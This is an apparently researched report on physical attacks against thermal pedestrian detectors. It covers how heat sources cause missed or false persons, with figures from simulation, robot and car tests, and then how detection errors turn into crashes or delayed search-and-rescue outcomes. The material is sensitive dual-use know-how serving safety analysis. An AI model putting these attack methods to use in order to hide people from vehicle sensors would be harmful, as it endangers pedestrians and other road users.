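The compression that hides a real person also makes a ghost fainter. The team set the Boson's equalization limit low enough to avoid this compression when measuring ghosts in the laboratory, but set it high for the outdoor tests of missed pedestrians. A Boson with one fixed setting would be unlikely to show both faults at full strength. Correcting one fault alone can also make another worse, according to the slides.

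An attacker could also disturb the camera electrically. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues showed that electromagnetic interference can interrupt data transfer from a thermal sensor and introduce errors, according to Bhupathiraju and colleagues. A monitoring program could probably detect a broken or missing picture more easily than a clear picture from which a person has disappeared.

### Results on simulated driving scenes

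To cover many scenes, the team recorded the effects of real heat sources and added them to images from FLIR ADAS. The table gives each detector's average precision (AP) for pedestrians, at the usual 50% overlap, before and after the equalization attack. The last two columns give the highest attack success rate (ASR) for false persons, which here means the share of images in which the detector reported the added shape as a pedestrian.

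| Detector | AP without the heat source | AP with the heat source | False person from calibration | False person from a reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 | Below 0.1 | 93.9% | 99.9% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.30 | Below 0.1 | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.73 | Below 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

The two YOLO detectors lost at least 71% and 67% of their scores, but they performed poorly even without a heat source, so their results give little idea of what would happen to a well-trained product. Faster R-CNN is the better test because it began with a reasonable score, and it lost at least 86% of it. All three losses are larger than the 50% in the official abstract by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

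The simulation applied linear equalization to every image, including many where a camera at an ordinary setting would not have used it. The scores therefore measure how much damage the fault does when it occurs, not how often it would occur on the road.

Cars were harder to hide than people. A source hot enough to push pedestrian scores below 0.1 lowered car scores less, and YOLOv8 still scored up to 0.25 on cars with the hottest source. The team attributes this partly to the detectors being better at detecting cars to begin with. YOLOv8 also lost accuracy more gradually than the other two detectors as the source became hotter, possibly because its original training included images with altered brightness and contrast.

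Changing the equalization method did not remove the problem. The team simulated CLAHE, which adjusts contrast region by region, and bi-histogram equalization, which treats dark and bright pixels separately. The detectors missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians with CLAHE and 72% to 87% with bi-histogram equalization. The team did not report matching miss rates without the heat source, and some of these people would probably have gone undetected anyway, especially with the YOLO detectors.

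### What sensor fusion saved

Combining a thermal camera with a visible-light camera should help, because a heat source that gives off no visible light does not change the color image. The study tested two detectors that use both images. A version of Faster R-CNN takes them together as a single four-channel input. DAMSDet extracts features from each image separately, then selects the more useful ones for each object. Both scored at least 0.94 for pedestrians under normal conditions, far better than the detectors that used thermal images alone.

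The combined Faster R-CNN and DAMSDet both became much worse at detecting pedestrians when the team altered only the thermal image. In the main text, their pedestrian scores fell by 0.80 and 0.31, respectively. The appendix lists scores of 0.24 and 0.55 after the change. The two sets of figures can't describe the same run, since 0.24 plus 0.80 is more than 1, the highest possible score. In both sets, DAMSDet kept more of its accuracy. The scores for cars fell by only 0.10 and 0.18, which suggests that the models relied on the thermal image mostly for people.

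The color image gave some protection against false persons from calibration. Their highest success rate was 69.7% against the combined Faster R-CNN and 56.4% against DAMSDet, compared with more than 90% against every thermal detector. The color image gave very little protection against lens reflections, which succeeded in up to 91.1% of images with Faster R-CNN and 98.0% with DAMSDet. Bhupathiraju and colleagues think the bright ghosts overwhelmed the models' feature selection. DAMSDet was especially vulnerable because it is designed to favor thermal features in case the color image has failed in poor light.

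Fusion thus helped DAMSDet find real people but gave it almost no protection against bright false ones. Requiring both cameras to detect a person would reject most false persons that appear only in the thermal image, but at night it would also reject real people whom only the thermal camera can detect. *The Heat is On* tested two research models, and a vehicle that also uses radar or lidar (distance measurement with laser pulses) may respond differently.

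### Tests with a ground robot and a car

In its first outdoor tests, the team used stationary cameras to record a pedestrian crossing 5 to 12 meters away at night. Without the heat lamp, all three detectors found the pedestrian with at least 96% accuracy at every distance. With the lamp, all three missed the pedestrian in every image from the Boson and the T2S. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it used the same detectors with and without the lamp, and they performed well without it.

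The attack worked less well on the XK-C130, possibly because its maker uses an undisclosed equalization method. At night, Faster R-CNN still found the pedestrian in 46% of this camera's images at 5 meters and 26% at 12 meters. By day, it found the pedestrian in 76% at 5 meters and 49% at 12 meters. In daytime images from the other two cameras, it again missed the pedestrian every time. However, the air or surfaces in the scene were at 31 to 33 °C, warm enough to weaken thermal contrast without an attacker, and the study gives no daytime detection rate without the lamp.

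The team then mounted the cameras on a ground robot and a car. The ranges in the table cover the different detectors, and those for missed pedestrians also cover both robot speeds.

| Test | FLIR Boson | InfiRay T2S | XK-C130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, robot at 5 and 10 km/h | 90–100% | 94–100% | 48–56% |
| Missed pedestrian, car at 40 km/h | 100% | 93–100% | 43–78% |
| False person from calibration, robot at up to 10 km/h | At least 61% | At least 94.6% | At least 81% |
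| False person from calibration, car at 40 km/h | At least 55.1% | At least 91.8% | At least 83.6% |
| False person from a reflection, robot at 2.5 km/h | 24–76% | Too faint | Too faint |

The slides give 73% instead of 93% as the T2S's lowest miss rate in the car test, and neither source explains the discrepancy.

In the car test for missed pedestrians, the vehicle approached from 50 meters away, which takes about 4.5 seconds at 40 km/h. A miss rate of 100% means the detector never reported the pedestrian during the approach. This is a sustained miss, regardless of how errors in neighboring frames are related. The clothing experiments never showed a sustained miss for a moving vehicle. However, the study doesn't report how many times the car made the approach or the detection rate for the moving car without the lamp.

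The Boson's 100% rate also depends on a setting the team chose. For the outdoor tests, they set the camera's equalization limit above the values in the image to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. The result shows that the fault can hide a pedestrian completely, but a Boson with a different setting might have detected them. The team reports no such adjustment for the T2S, so that camera's almost equally high rates are stronger evidence.

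The confidence threshold probably doesn't explain the misses. Many of the patches in the clothing tests stopped working when researchers lowered the threshold, but the YOLO detectors here already used a low threshold of 0.25 and still missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the cameras. An operator would have little room to lower it further to recover these detections.

### From a false shape to a false stop

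The false people from calibration lasted while the car drove 500 meters, which takes about 45 seconds at 40 km/h. The 91% in the abstract is the result for the T2S. The lowest rate for the Boson, the only one of the three cameras that the team labels automotive, was 55.1%.

The study ran detectors on the images without an automatic braking system, so a high rate of false detections does not mean that a car would brake as often. A patch left by calibration stays in the same place in the image, whereas a real pedestrian grows larger and usually shifts as the car approaches. Software that tracks objects over time might reject the patch for that reason, or because radar detects nothing there. It might also accept the patch as a person walking ahead at the car's own speed. These experiments don't show which would happen in a particular car.

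Distance limits false persons more than missed ones. The lamp was small, so it had to be within a few meters of the camera to produce a shape the size of a pedestrian. The team suggests that larger hot surfaces, such as exhaust manifolds, could do the same from farther away, but it did not test any. It did not try the reflection attack from a car, because driving fast so close to the lamp would have risked a collision. Even on the slow robot, two of the three detectors reported the false person in less than 30% of images, compared with more than 99% in the simulation, which added shapes to a dataset.

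A heat source doesn't have to be as close to the camera to hide a person as it does to create a false one. The study says its heat sources were 0.5 to 5 meters from the camera, but some of its tests of equalization used longer distances, including the approach by car. An attacker therefore has more choice about where to put a heat source when trying to hide a pedestrian than when trying to create a false one, and there are more situations in which an ordinary hot object could cause a miss by accident.

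No other team appears to have repeated the driving tests. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey, rates the attacks as highly practical, but it bases this rating on the results of *The Heat is On*. The survey lists tests on actual automotive systems among the unsolved problems.

### Are these automotive cameras?

The three cameras are commercial products, but there is no good evidence that any is automotive grade, meaning qualified by its maker for use in production cars. In their slides, Bhupathiraju and colleagues assign the T2S to robotics and the XK-C130 to drones. They label only the Boson "automotive", and its maker's documents support a weaker description.

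FLIR's 2021 datasheet says the Boson thermal camera is designed for an "industrial / military environment" and lists an automotive driver's vision system among its possible uses. Teledyne FLIR's *Boson Uncooled LWIR OEM Thermal Camera Module* (2025) mentions automotive development kits, which let engineers try thermal imaging on test vehicles, but no automotive qualification. A product notice published by Photonics Media (2018) calls the sensor in such a kit "automotive-qualified" and says it is used on vehicles from General Motors, Mercedes, Audi and BMW. FLIR's own announcement of the kit names the same four carmakers but refers to thermal imagers in general, so the notice probably turned a general statement into a claim about the Boson.

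In January 2026, the company introduced the Tura, which it describes as automotive-qualified and as the first thermal camera to meet ASIL-B (Teledyne FLIR OEM, 2026). ASIL-B is a safety level in ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in vehicles. If the Tura is the first, the Boson did not have this rating when the team tested it.

*The Heat is On* didn't test the Tura, and the camera's ISO 26262 rating doesn't settle whether it has the same faults. The standard deals mainly with malfunctioning electronics, but a camera that compresses its gray levels around a hot object is working as designed. The Tura also has no shutter, so it has to calibrate from the scene somehow, and only a test could show whether a hot object leaves a false shape behind. Bhupathiraju and colleagues reported the faults to the makers of the cameras they tested, along with processing changes that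 reduced the errors in their experiments. They had no reply when the study appeared, and Rampazzi told the University of Florida that she doesn't expect one, because the companies keep their processing secret.

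## When does a detection error become a road crash?

A missed pedestrian leads to a crash if the car does not react until it is too close to stop. Before that point, a later detection can still correct the error. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used no automatic braking in their driving tests with heat sources, so the tests did not show whether a car would have stopped in time. In a complete vehicle, tracking software links the detector's boxes from one frame to the next, and other software predicts where the person will go, plans the car's path and operates the brakes. Any of these steps can compensate for a detection error or introduce a new one.

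### How much time the car has

This illustrative example uses invented inputs. A car takes 0.3 seconds to react to a detection and then brakes at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

where v is the speed in meters per second, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the car travels 3.3 m during the delay and 8.8 m while braking, or about 12 m in total. If a person first comes into range at 20 m, about 8 m remain in which a detection would still be early enough. The car covers them in 0.7 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 21 frames.

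| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to spare, person in range at 20 m | Frames | Impact speed if first detected at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.5 m | 1.5 s | 45 | Stops in time |
| 40 km/h | 12.2 m | 0.7 s | 21 | 27 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 17.9 m | 0.15 s | 4 | 42 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 24.8 m | None | 0 | 55 km/h |

Speed matters so much because braking distance grows with its square. At 30 km/h, the detector can miss a person for a second and a half without causing a collision, but at 60 km/h the car hits the person even if the detector works from the first frame.

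A thermal camera can often detect a person well beyond 20 m. In *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024) measured how a thermal detector's confidence fell with distance. At a threshold of 80%, its range was 90 m with a low-resolution camera and 140 m with a standard one. At 60 km/h, a range of 90 m would give the car in the example almost 4 seconds to spare, or more than 100 frames. Most of the team work for the sensor maker Lynred. The ranges also come from average scores, so the detector must have missed some people at those distances. Still, on an open road, an error has to last for seconds to cause a crash. The 20 m in the example is more typical of someone who steps out from behind a parked car.

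As with the clothing tests, extra frames help only if the misses are at least partly independent. A detector that misses the person in half of all frames has a 0.5²¹ chance, or about 5 in 10 million, of missing them in all 21 frames if the misses are independent, and a one-half chance if the misses are fully correlated. If the misses come in blocks of seven frames, the detector has only three independent chances to detect the person, and it fails on all three one time in eight.

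### Why one detection may not be enough

These figures assume that the car brakes after a single detection. Many systems wait for several in a row, so that one false detection doesn't trigger the brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list the settings of two open-source driving systems. Baidu's Apollo starts tracking an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. Autoware's thresholds are three detections and five misses.

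Of the 2,097,152 possible sequences of 21 hits and misses, 1,055,026 contain no run of four hits. If the detector misses the person in half the frames, independently, a tracker that needs four consecutive detections therefore has about a 50% chance of never starting, compared with 5 in 10 million if one detection were enough. If the tracker needs three, the chance is about 20%. A detector that finds a person in half the frames could thus be almost perfectly safe or quite dangerous, depending on how many consecutive detections the tracker needs, which studies of detectors rarely cover.

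Once a tracker has started following a pedestrian, it can continue through brief detection failures. At 30 frames per second, a tracker that tolerates five misses in a row can bridge a gap of about a sixth of a second. One research system that Wang and colleagues tested keeps an object until it has been missing for 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds. This would be long enough to keep track of a real person through most short failures, but the system would also keep a false detection for 1.3 seconds after it was last detected.

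### Studies that count collisions

Wang and colleagues describe their study as the first to measure how attacks on object detectors affect a whole driving system. They filmed stop signs carrying adversarial patterns and measured how often four visible-light detectors found them at each distance. They fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard speed and steering controls. The attacks, taken from earlier papers, had defeated the detectors in 5% to 71% of frames. None made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each speed where the system worked properly without an attack.

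The attacks failed because they were weakest at close range. At 30 mph (48 km/h), the simulated car needed about 15 m to stop. Just beyond that distance, one detector still detected the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had picked it up before the car had to brake.

When the team redesigned the attacks around the car's stopping distance, the average violation rate rose from zero to around 70%. The original zero rate also depended on how hard the car could brake. In a separate comparison at 35 mph (56 km/h), one of the original attacks never succeeded when the car braked at 6 m/s², but when it braked at 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

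Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern for visible-light cameras. The table shows their combined results for three detectors, each tested ten times at each speed.

| Speed | Collisions, original T-shirt | Collisions, redesigned T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
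| All speeds | 42 of 90 (47%) | 74 of 90 (82%) |

The original T-shirt was twelve times as dangerous at 35 mph as at 25 mph, so an average over speeds, such as the 47%, is a poor estimate of the danger on any particular street. The paper gives no matching collision rate for ordinary clothes. The oldest of the three detectors accounts for more than half of the original T-shirt's collisions, so some of these may have been due to a poor detector rather than the shirt.

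The simulation also simplified the misses by dropping each detection at random, independently of the others, at the rate measured for that distance. Real misses tend to come in runs. A long run of misses can make the tracker drop a person, but hits also come in runs, which makes it easier to start tracking someone. It isn't clear whether more realistic sequences would have produced more collisions or fewer.

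*AdROD* (2026) tested a stop-sign pattern based on Wang and colleagues' method in a different simulator. Without a defense, the share of missed stops depended mainly on the car's speed and hardly on how many frames it analyzed per second. That would make sense if successive frames repeat the same error, because extra frames would then add little information.

The duration of a miss can also be misleading if the car's speed isn't given. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car approached a person with a printed pattern, and a small visible-light detector missed the person for more than 2 seconds over the last 4 m. The car's average speed over that distance was therefore below 7.2 km/h, about a brisk walking pace. A car with the braking values from the example could stop from that speed in less than a meter. At 40 km/h, it would cover the last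 4 m in 0.36 seconds and would have had to start braking long before that. The detector did miss the person for a sustained period, but this doesn't show that the pattern would cause a crash at normal road speeds.

None of these studies used a thermal camera, and there is no known closed-loop test of an attack on thermal sensing, meaning a test in which the system's own decisions change how the car moves and therefore what it sees next. The camera maker's demonstration of automatic braking with thermal fusion measured stops on a test track, but without an attack. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* says thermal spoofing can trigger emergency braking, but the experiments it cites measured only detections. The best available estimate of how often a thermal miss would end in a collision has to combine thermal detection rates with visible-light driving studies, and that combination is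 untested.

### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, which used lidar, radar and visible-light cameras. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed how the system processed its detections of her.

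| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
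| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions when predicting her path, so it could not determine that she had been moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the usual measure of a detector, the system had found an object in time, but it made errors in tracking and prediction.

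At 44 mph (71 km/h), a car with the delay and braking from the earlier example needs about 34 m to stop, so it has to react about 1.7 seconds before impact. Uber's system would have needed longer because it also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. But 1.7 seconds before impact, it still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

The system recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait another second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers, but here the delay worsened the consequences of missing a real hazard. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began, and she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

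A thermal camera might have helped, since a person would normally have stood out well at 56 °F (13 °C). But the other sensors had already detected her, so thermal images would have prevented the crash only if they had led the software to classify her correctly or to brake for a warm moving object without identifying it.

### Which safeguards can absorb the error

The Volvo's own AEB could probably have prevented the death, but it was inactive while Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the results don't show how reliably the AEB would have detected the pedestrian.

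An AEB system typically decides when to brake by estimating the time to collision. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) gives the standard formula:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

A car travelling at 11.1 m/s, for example, covers 20 m in 1.8 seconds. The study treats automatic emergency braking (AEB) as one of several safeguards, along with a check that blocks commands outside a safe range and a simulated driver who reacts to danger. These safeguards address different errors. A limit on commands can stop extreme acceleration or steering, but it can't reveal that a pedestrian went undetected, because holding a steady speed is a normal command. A driver can notice the pedestrian, but only if they are watching the road and have time to react.

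If AEB and the main system rely on the same camera, one problem can disable both, which is called a common-cause failure. Even when AEB works separately, it needs a stable track of the obstacle. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) added AEB to a simulated driving system. The car then drove without fault in 11 scenes where it had previously caused a collision, but it still caused collisions in 12 others. In one of these, a sudden jump in the estimated distance reset the obstacle's track, so the software lost its history, as also happened in Tempe. The car began braking only about half a second before impact.

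Sensor fusion can compensate for an error that affects only one camera. Jobert and colleagues show that a visible-light detector can classify pictures of people on displays as real pedestrians, an error that a thermal camera could help correct. When they placed water droplets larger than about 3 mm in front of both cameras, the visible-light detector's confidence fell below the 80% threshold, while the thermal detector's score was unaffected. These results are good reasons to add a thermal camera to automatic emergency braking, but they are weaker evidence about attacks on the thermal camera itself, especially at night.

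### Reflective clothing on a test track

The clearest evidence that clothing can defeat braking systems in cars on sale comes from tests of ordinary safety wear. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes night tests in which three 2023 models each drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) toward an adult dummy crossing the road. None of the tests involved a thermal camera. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports that all three cars used visible-light cameras and two also had radar.

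The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The table shows the average speed reduction before impact for two of the cars, with their low beams on. A reduction of 100% would mean the car stopped in time.

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
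| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed down for the dummy wearing reflective strips. The contrast was clearest at 20 lux, the recommended lighting for a crosswalk, where the Mazda reduced its speed by 84% for the same dummy in plain black. On an unlit road with low beams, the strips made no difference to the Honda because it didn't react to the dummy in any outfit.

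Overall, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of trials and the Mazda in 88%. These rates cover all the outfits, so they don't measure the effect of reflective clothing. They also depend on when Kidd and Spivey ended each series, because they stopped early if a car repeatedly failed to react or repeatedly almost stopped. The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit the dummy in only one of 53 trials. The dummy was wearing the strips in that trial, and the car still slowed by 82%. The Subaru's results show that this failure is not inevitable with visible-light cameras.

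Reflective strips on joints help human drivers because their movement looks like a person walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have detected separate segments rather than a complete human form. If so, the strips acted somewhat like the thermal patterns that break up a warm torso, although they weren't designed to prevent detection. The test shows that a detection failure caused by clothing can persist through a production car's tracking and braking software and end in a collision. It doesn't show how the strips would appear to a thermal camera, which doesn't depend on reflected headlights.

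Newer cars appear to avoid pedestrians better at night, but clothing can still prevent detection. The motoring organization AAA found that nighttime avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports. In AAA's tests, the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others. IIHS found earlier that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Natural failures at night are so common that they probably cause far more harm today than deliberate attacks on car cameras.

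### Braking for a person who isn't there

Needless braking mainly endangers the people behind the car, and a false detection, like a missed one, does much more damage if it lasts. In another example with invented inputs, two cars travel at 40 km/h, one second apart, and both can brake at 7 m/s². If the first brakes to a stop for a person who isn't there and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car hits it at about 32 km/h. If the first car brakes for only half a second and then holds its lower speed, the second stays almost 6 m behind.

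The best closed-loop evidence on deliberately caused braking involves lidar, not thermal cameras. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated cars that share lidar data, with an attacker falsifying some of it. The victim braked needlessly on 9 of 12 roads and lost an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52% of its speed, within a second. These figures imply a starting speed of only about 22 km/h, so the results may not apply to faster traffic. In a second scenario, the attack made a real stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, which delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The same weakness could therefore cause both needless and late braking in a complete driving system.

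A false person in a thermal image might not have the same effect. A dark patch left by calibration doesn't grow as the car moves, so software that judges distance by size would calculate a closing speed of zero, and automatic emergency braking should not react. The patch could cause more trouble when the car is stopped, because a real person standing in front of the car would also keep the same size and position. An automated car might then stay stopped, possibly until the next calibration removed the patch. Nobody appears to have tested either case.

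Crash records give little idea of how often needless braking causes collisions. An NTSB report lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The report doesn't give the causes, so needless braking may have contributed to many of these crashes or to none.

The Tempe crash shows that developers can't remove this risk simply by making a car less likely to brake. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the opposite trade-off in one driving model. Additional training raised the share of cases in which the model planned a collision-free path from 55.9% to 74.0%, but its rate of braking in matching scenes with no reason to brake rose to 12.8%. The test scored the planned paths without driving them, so it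 doesn't show how many rear-end collisions the extra braking would cause, but it does show why developers have to report both errors together.

### Who would gain from an attack

Pedestrians are unlikely to wear clothing to hide from a car's sensors, because they are the ones the car would hit. The exceptions are people who want to be injured or who badly underestimate the danger. Accidental exposure seems more likely. Someone who wears patterned clothing to avoid security cameras may also cross a street in it, and an approaching car could then fail to detect them.

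An attacker can use a heat source to hide someone else, so they don't have to risk their own safety. Bhupathiraju and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to cause a collision, trigger emergency braking or immobilize a vehicle, but they don't discuss who would want this or why. Someone who wanted to hurt a particular person would need a suitable car to arrive at the right moment and every other safeguard to fail. The method is better suited to someone who doesn't care which pedestrian is hurt.

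An attacker has more obvious reasons to stop a vehicle. A thief might want a delivery vehicle's cargo, a protester might want to block a robotaxi service, and a fraudster might want to provoke a rear-end collision for the insurance money. These motives are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. The closest cases in the NTSB report are two incidents in which a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped Uber test vehicle, and neither involved deceiving its sensors.

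There are also much simpler ways to stop an automated car. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) used a real vehicle to study how people behave when they cross paths with an autonomous car and one of them has to yield. If people learn that such cars always give way, they can stop one by stepping into the road or leaving a large object there. An attacker who instead makes a thermal sensor detect a false person doesn't have to stand in front of a moving car, and may leave nothing to see afterwards. The lack of visible evidence also makes these attacks difficult to count, because an operator who finds an empty road may record an ordinary sensor fault.

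## What happens when a search misses a person or follows a false signal?

A search drone usually has longer to correct a missed detection than a car, which has only seconds, but an error that isn't caught during the flight affects the rest of the search. If the drone misses the person, the team marks the area as searched and moves on. If it reports someone who isn't there, people and aircraft lose time checking. Both errors do harm by delaying the rescue, because a casualty's chances of survival fall with time.

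### Who does what in a thermal search

Norwegian police adopted drones nationwide in 2022, after a trial in which the drones rarely found the missing person. Before that, their only comparable tool was the manned helicopter. In *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations*, Superintendent Andreas Aalstad Nilsen describes the methods his unit then developed. The search starts from a map of where similar people have turned up, based on a database of more than 50,000 incidents. The drone flies over the most likely areas at about 100 m and 2 to 5 m per second. It makes one or two passes over open land and two to four over denser vegetation, from different directions.

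Software can fly the search pattern, but the pilot usually has to spot the person on a screen. Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026) also say in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* that rescue teams generally examine thermal images by eye. From 100 m, an adult lying on the ground is only about 18 to 22 pixels long. Nilsen cites an eye-tracking study in which untrained pilots looked mostly at the upper center of the screen and neglected the sides and bottom, so a pilot can miss a person the camera recorded clearly.

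Experimental systems automate more of the work. A drone from Kennesaw State University flies its own grid and sends video to the rescue team's ground station, while an AI system interprets the data, as one of its developers explains in The Conway Daily Sun. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes drones that choose among five strategies, such as following trails or waterways, based on the terrain, the weather and a profile of the missing person. In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), a drone looking for someone who has fallen overboard updates a map of the person's likely positions and always heads for the most likely one. The update relies on an assumed detection accuracy, and if that figure is too high, the drone will leave the right place too early.

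How the pilot and the detector divide the work also affects which attacks could succeed. A pilot might recognize a person whom a detector misses because of patterned clothing, but a hot object that compresses the image's contrast would hinder the pilot too.

### What an empty search proves

The chance that a search succeeds is the probability that the person is in the area, p, multiplied by the probability of detecting them if they are, d. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, add up this product over all the areas searched. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the person is in the area:

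p′ = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

The numerator is the probability that the person was there and the search missed them. The denominator is the total probability of finding nothing.

In a hypothetical example, a team estimates a 60% chance that the missing person is in area A, 25% in area B and 15% in area C. It searches A and finds no one.

| Area | Before the search | After, if detection is 90% reliable | After, if detection is 45% reliable |
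|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 13% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 54% | 34% |
| C | 15% | 33% | 21% |

A team moves on to area B because it believes its search of area A had a 90% chance of detecting a person there. If the chance was really 45%, the person is still most likely in A.

Searching area A again helps only if the second pass could detect someone the first pass missed. *Optimal Distributed Searching in the Plane with and without Uncertainty* (2014) multiplies an area's initial weight by (1 − d) for every empty pass, where d is the chance that a pass detects a person who is there. With d at 45%, a second empty pass lowers the probability that the person is in A from 45% to 31%. If both passes fail for the same reason, the probability stays at 45%, but a team that assumes a 90% detection rate and independent passes would calculate 1.5%. Flying from another direction can reveal someone behind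 a boulder, but not someone whose surface is as cold as the ground.

Lasting causes of missed detections matter more in a search than in driving. In the Norwegian method, the image covers about 60 m of ground in the direction of flight, so a person stays in view for 12 to 30 seconds. A brief miss hardly matters in that time, but canopy, a covering or thermal crossover can hide the person for the whole pass.

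The expensive search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, illustrates the risk that a shared cause will disable more than one signal. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two recorders. Stone and colleagues later put the chance of detecting at least one beacon within range at 92% if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 72% if they always survived or failed together. They settled on 77%. The wreck lay in an area the ships had covered thoroughly, and both beacons had probably failed.

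The team had doubted the beacons enough to produce a second map that assumed they were silent, and the wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas. Searchers found it in 2011 after a week of searching underwater. Stone and colleagues also capped their estimates of the sensors' detection probability at 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' figures had proved optimistic in earlier searches. In hindsight, they would have jointly estimated the wreck's location and the probability that the beacons had failed.

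A thermal search could do the same with two possibilities, a warm person in the open and a cold or covered one. Each flight that finds no one would then lower the probability that the person is in the area searched and raise the probability that they are cold or covered.

### How often thermal flights find people

Detection rates vary so much that no single value of d would be safe to use. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*, whose morning results appeared earlier, gives counts for all seven flights over two sites in Tanzania in March 2017. Students stood or sat in open to partly wooded terrain, and an algorithm looked for human-sized spots among the hottest 1% of pixels. The reports include real people and repeated counts of the same object.

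| Take-off and site | People | Found from 70 m / 100 m | Reports from 70 m / 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:23, site 2 (March 23) | 11 | 11 / 11 | 15 / 11 |
| 07:32, site 1 | 22 | 17 / 18 | 31 / 26 |
| 16:06, site 1 | 23 | 3 / 3 | 187 / 117 |
| 18:46, site 1 | 15 | 9 / 8 | 44 / 57 |
| 19:02, site 1 | 15 | 10 / 11 | 11 / 19 |
| 19:12, site 2 (March 22) | 25 | 7 / 7 | 289 / 431 |
| 19:12, site 2 (March 23) | 7 | 3 / 4 | 225 / 345 |

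Height made no meaningful difference to how many people the algorithm found, but time of day did. On March 23, it found everyone at site 2 in the morning and only about half the people there in the evening, though the students' hiding places may account for part of the gap. At 16:06, it found 13%. If a search with that detection rate found no one, the probability that the missing person was in the area would fall only from 60% to 57%, which is little reason to search elsewhere.

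Dense forest requires a slower method. The drone that found 38 of 42 hidden people covered about 6 hectares in eight flights, according to Venkat and Anjali. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020), an earlier paper by the same developers, explains that merging the images before running the detector works better than combining detections from separate images. A drone flying the Norwegian single-pass pattern at 3 m per second, with lines 50 m apart, covers about 54 hectares an hour, ignoring turns. A planner must therefore choose between a high chance of detection in a small area and a lower chance in a much larger one.

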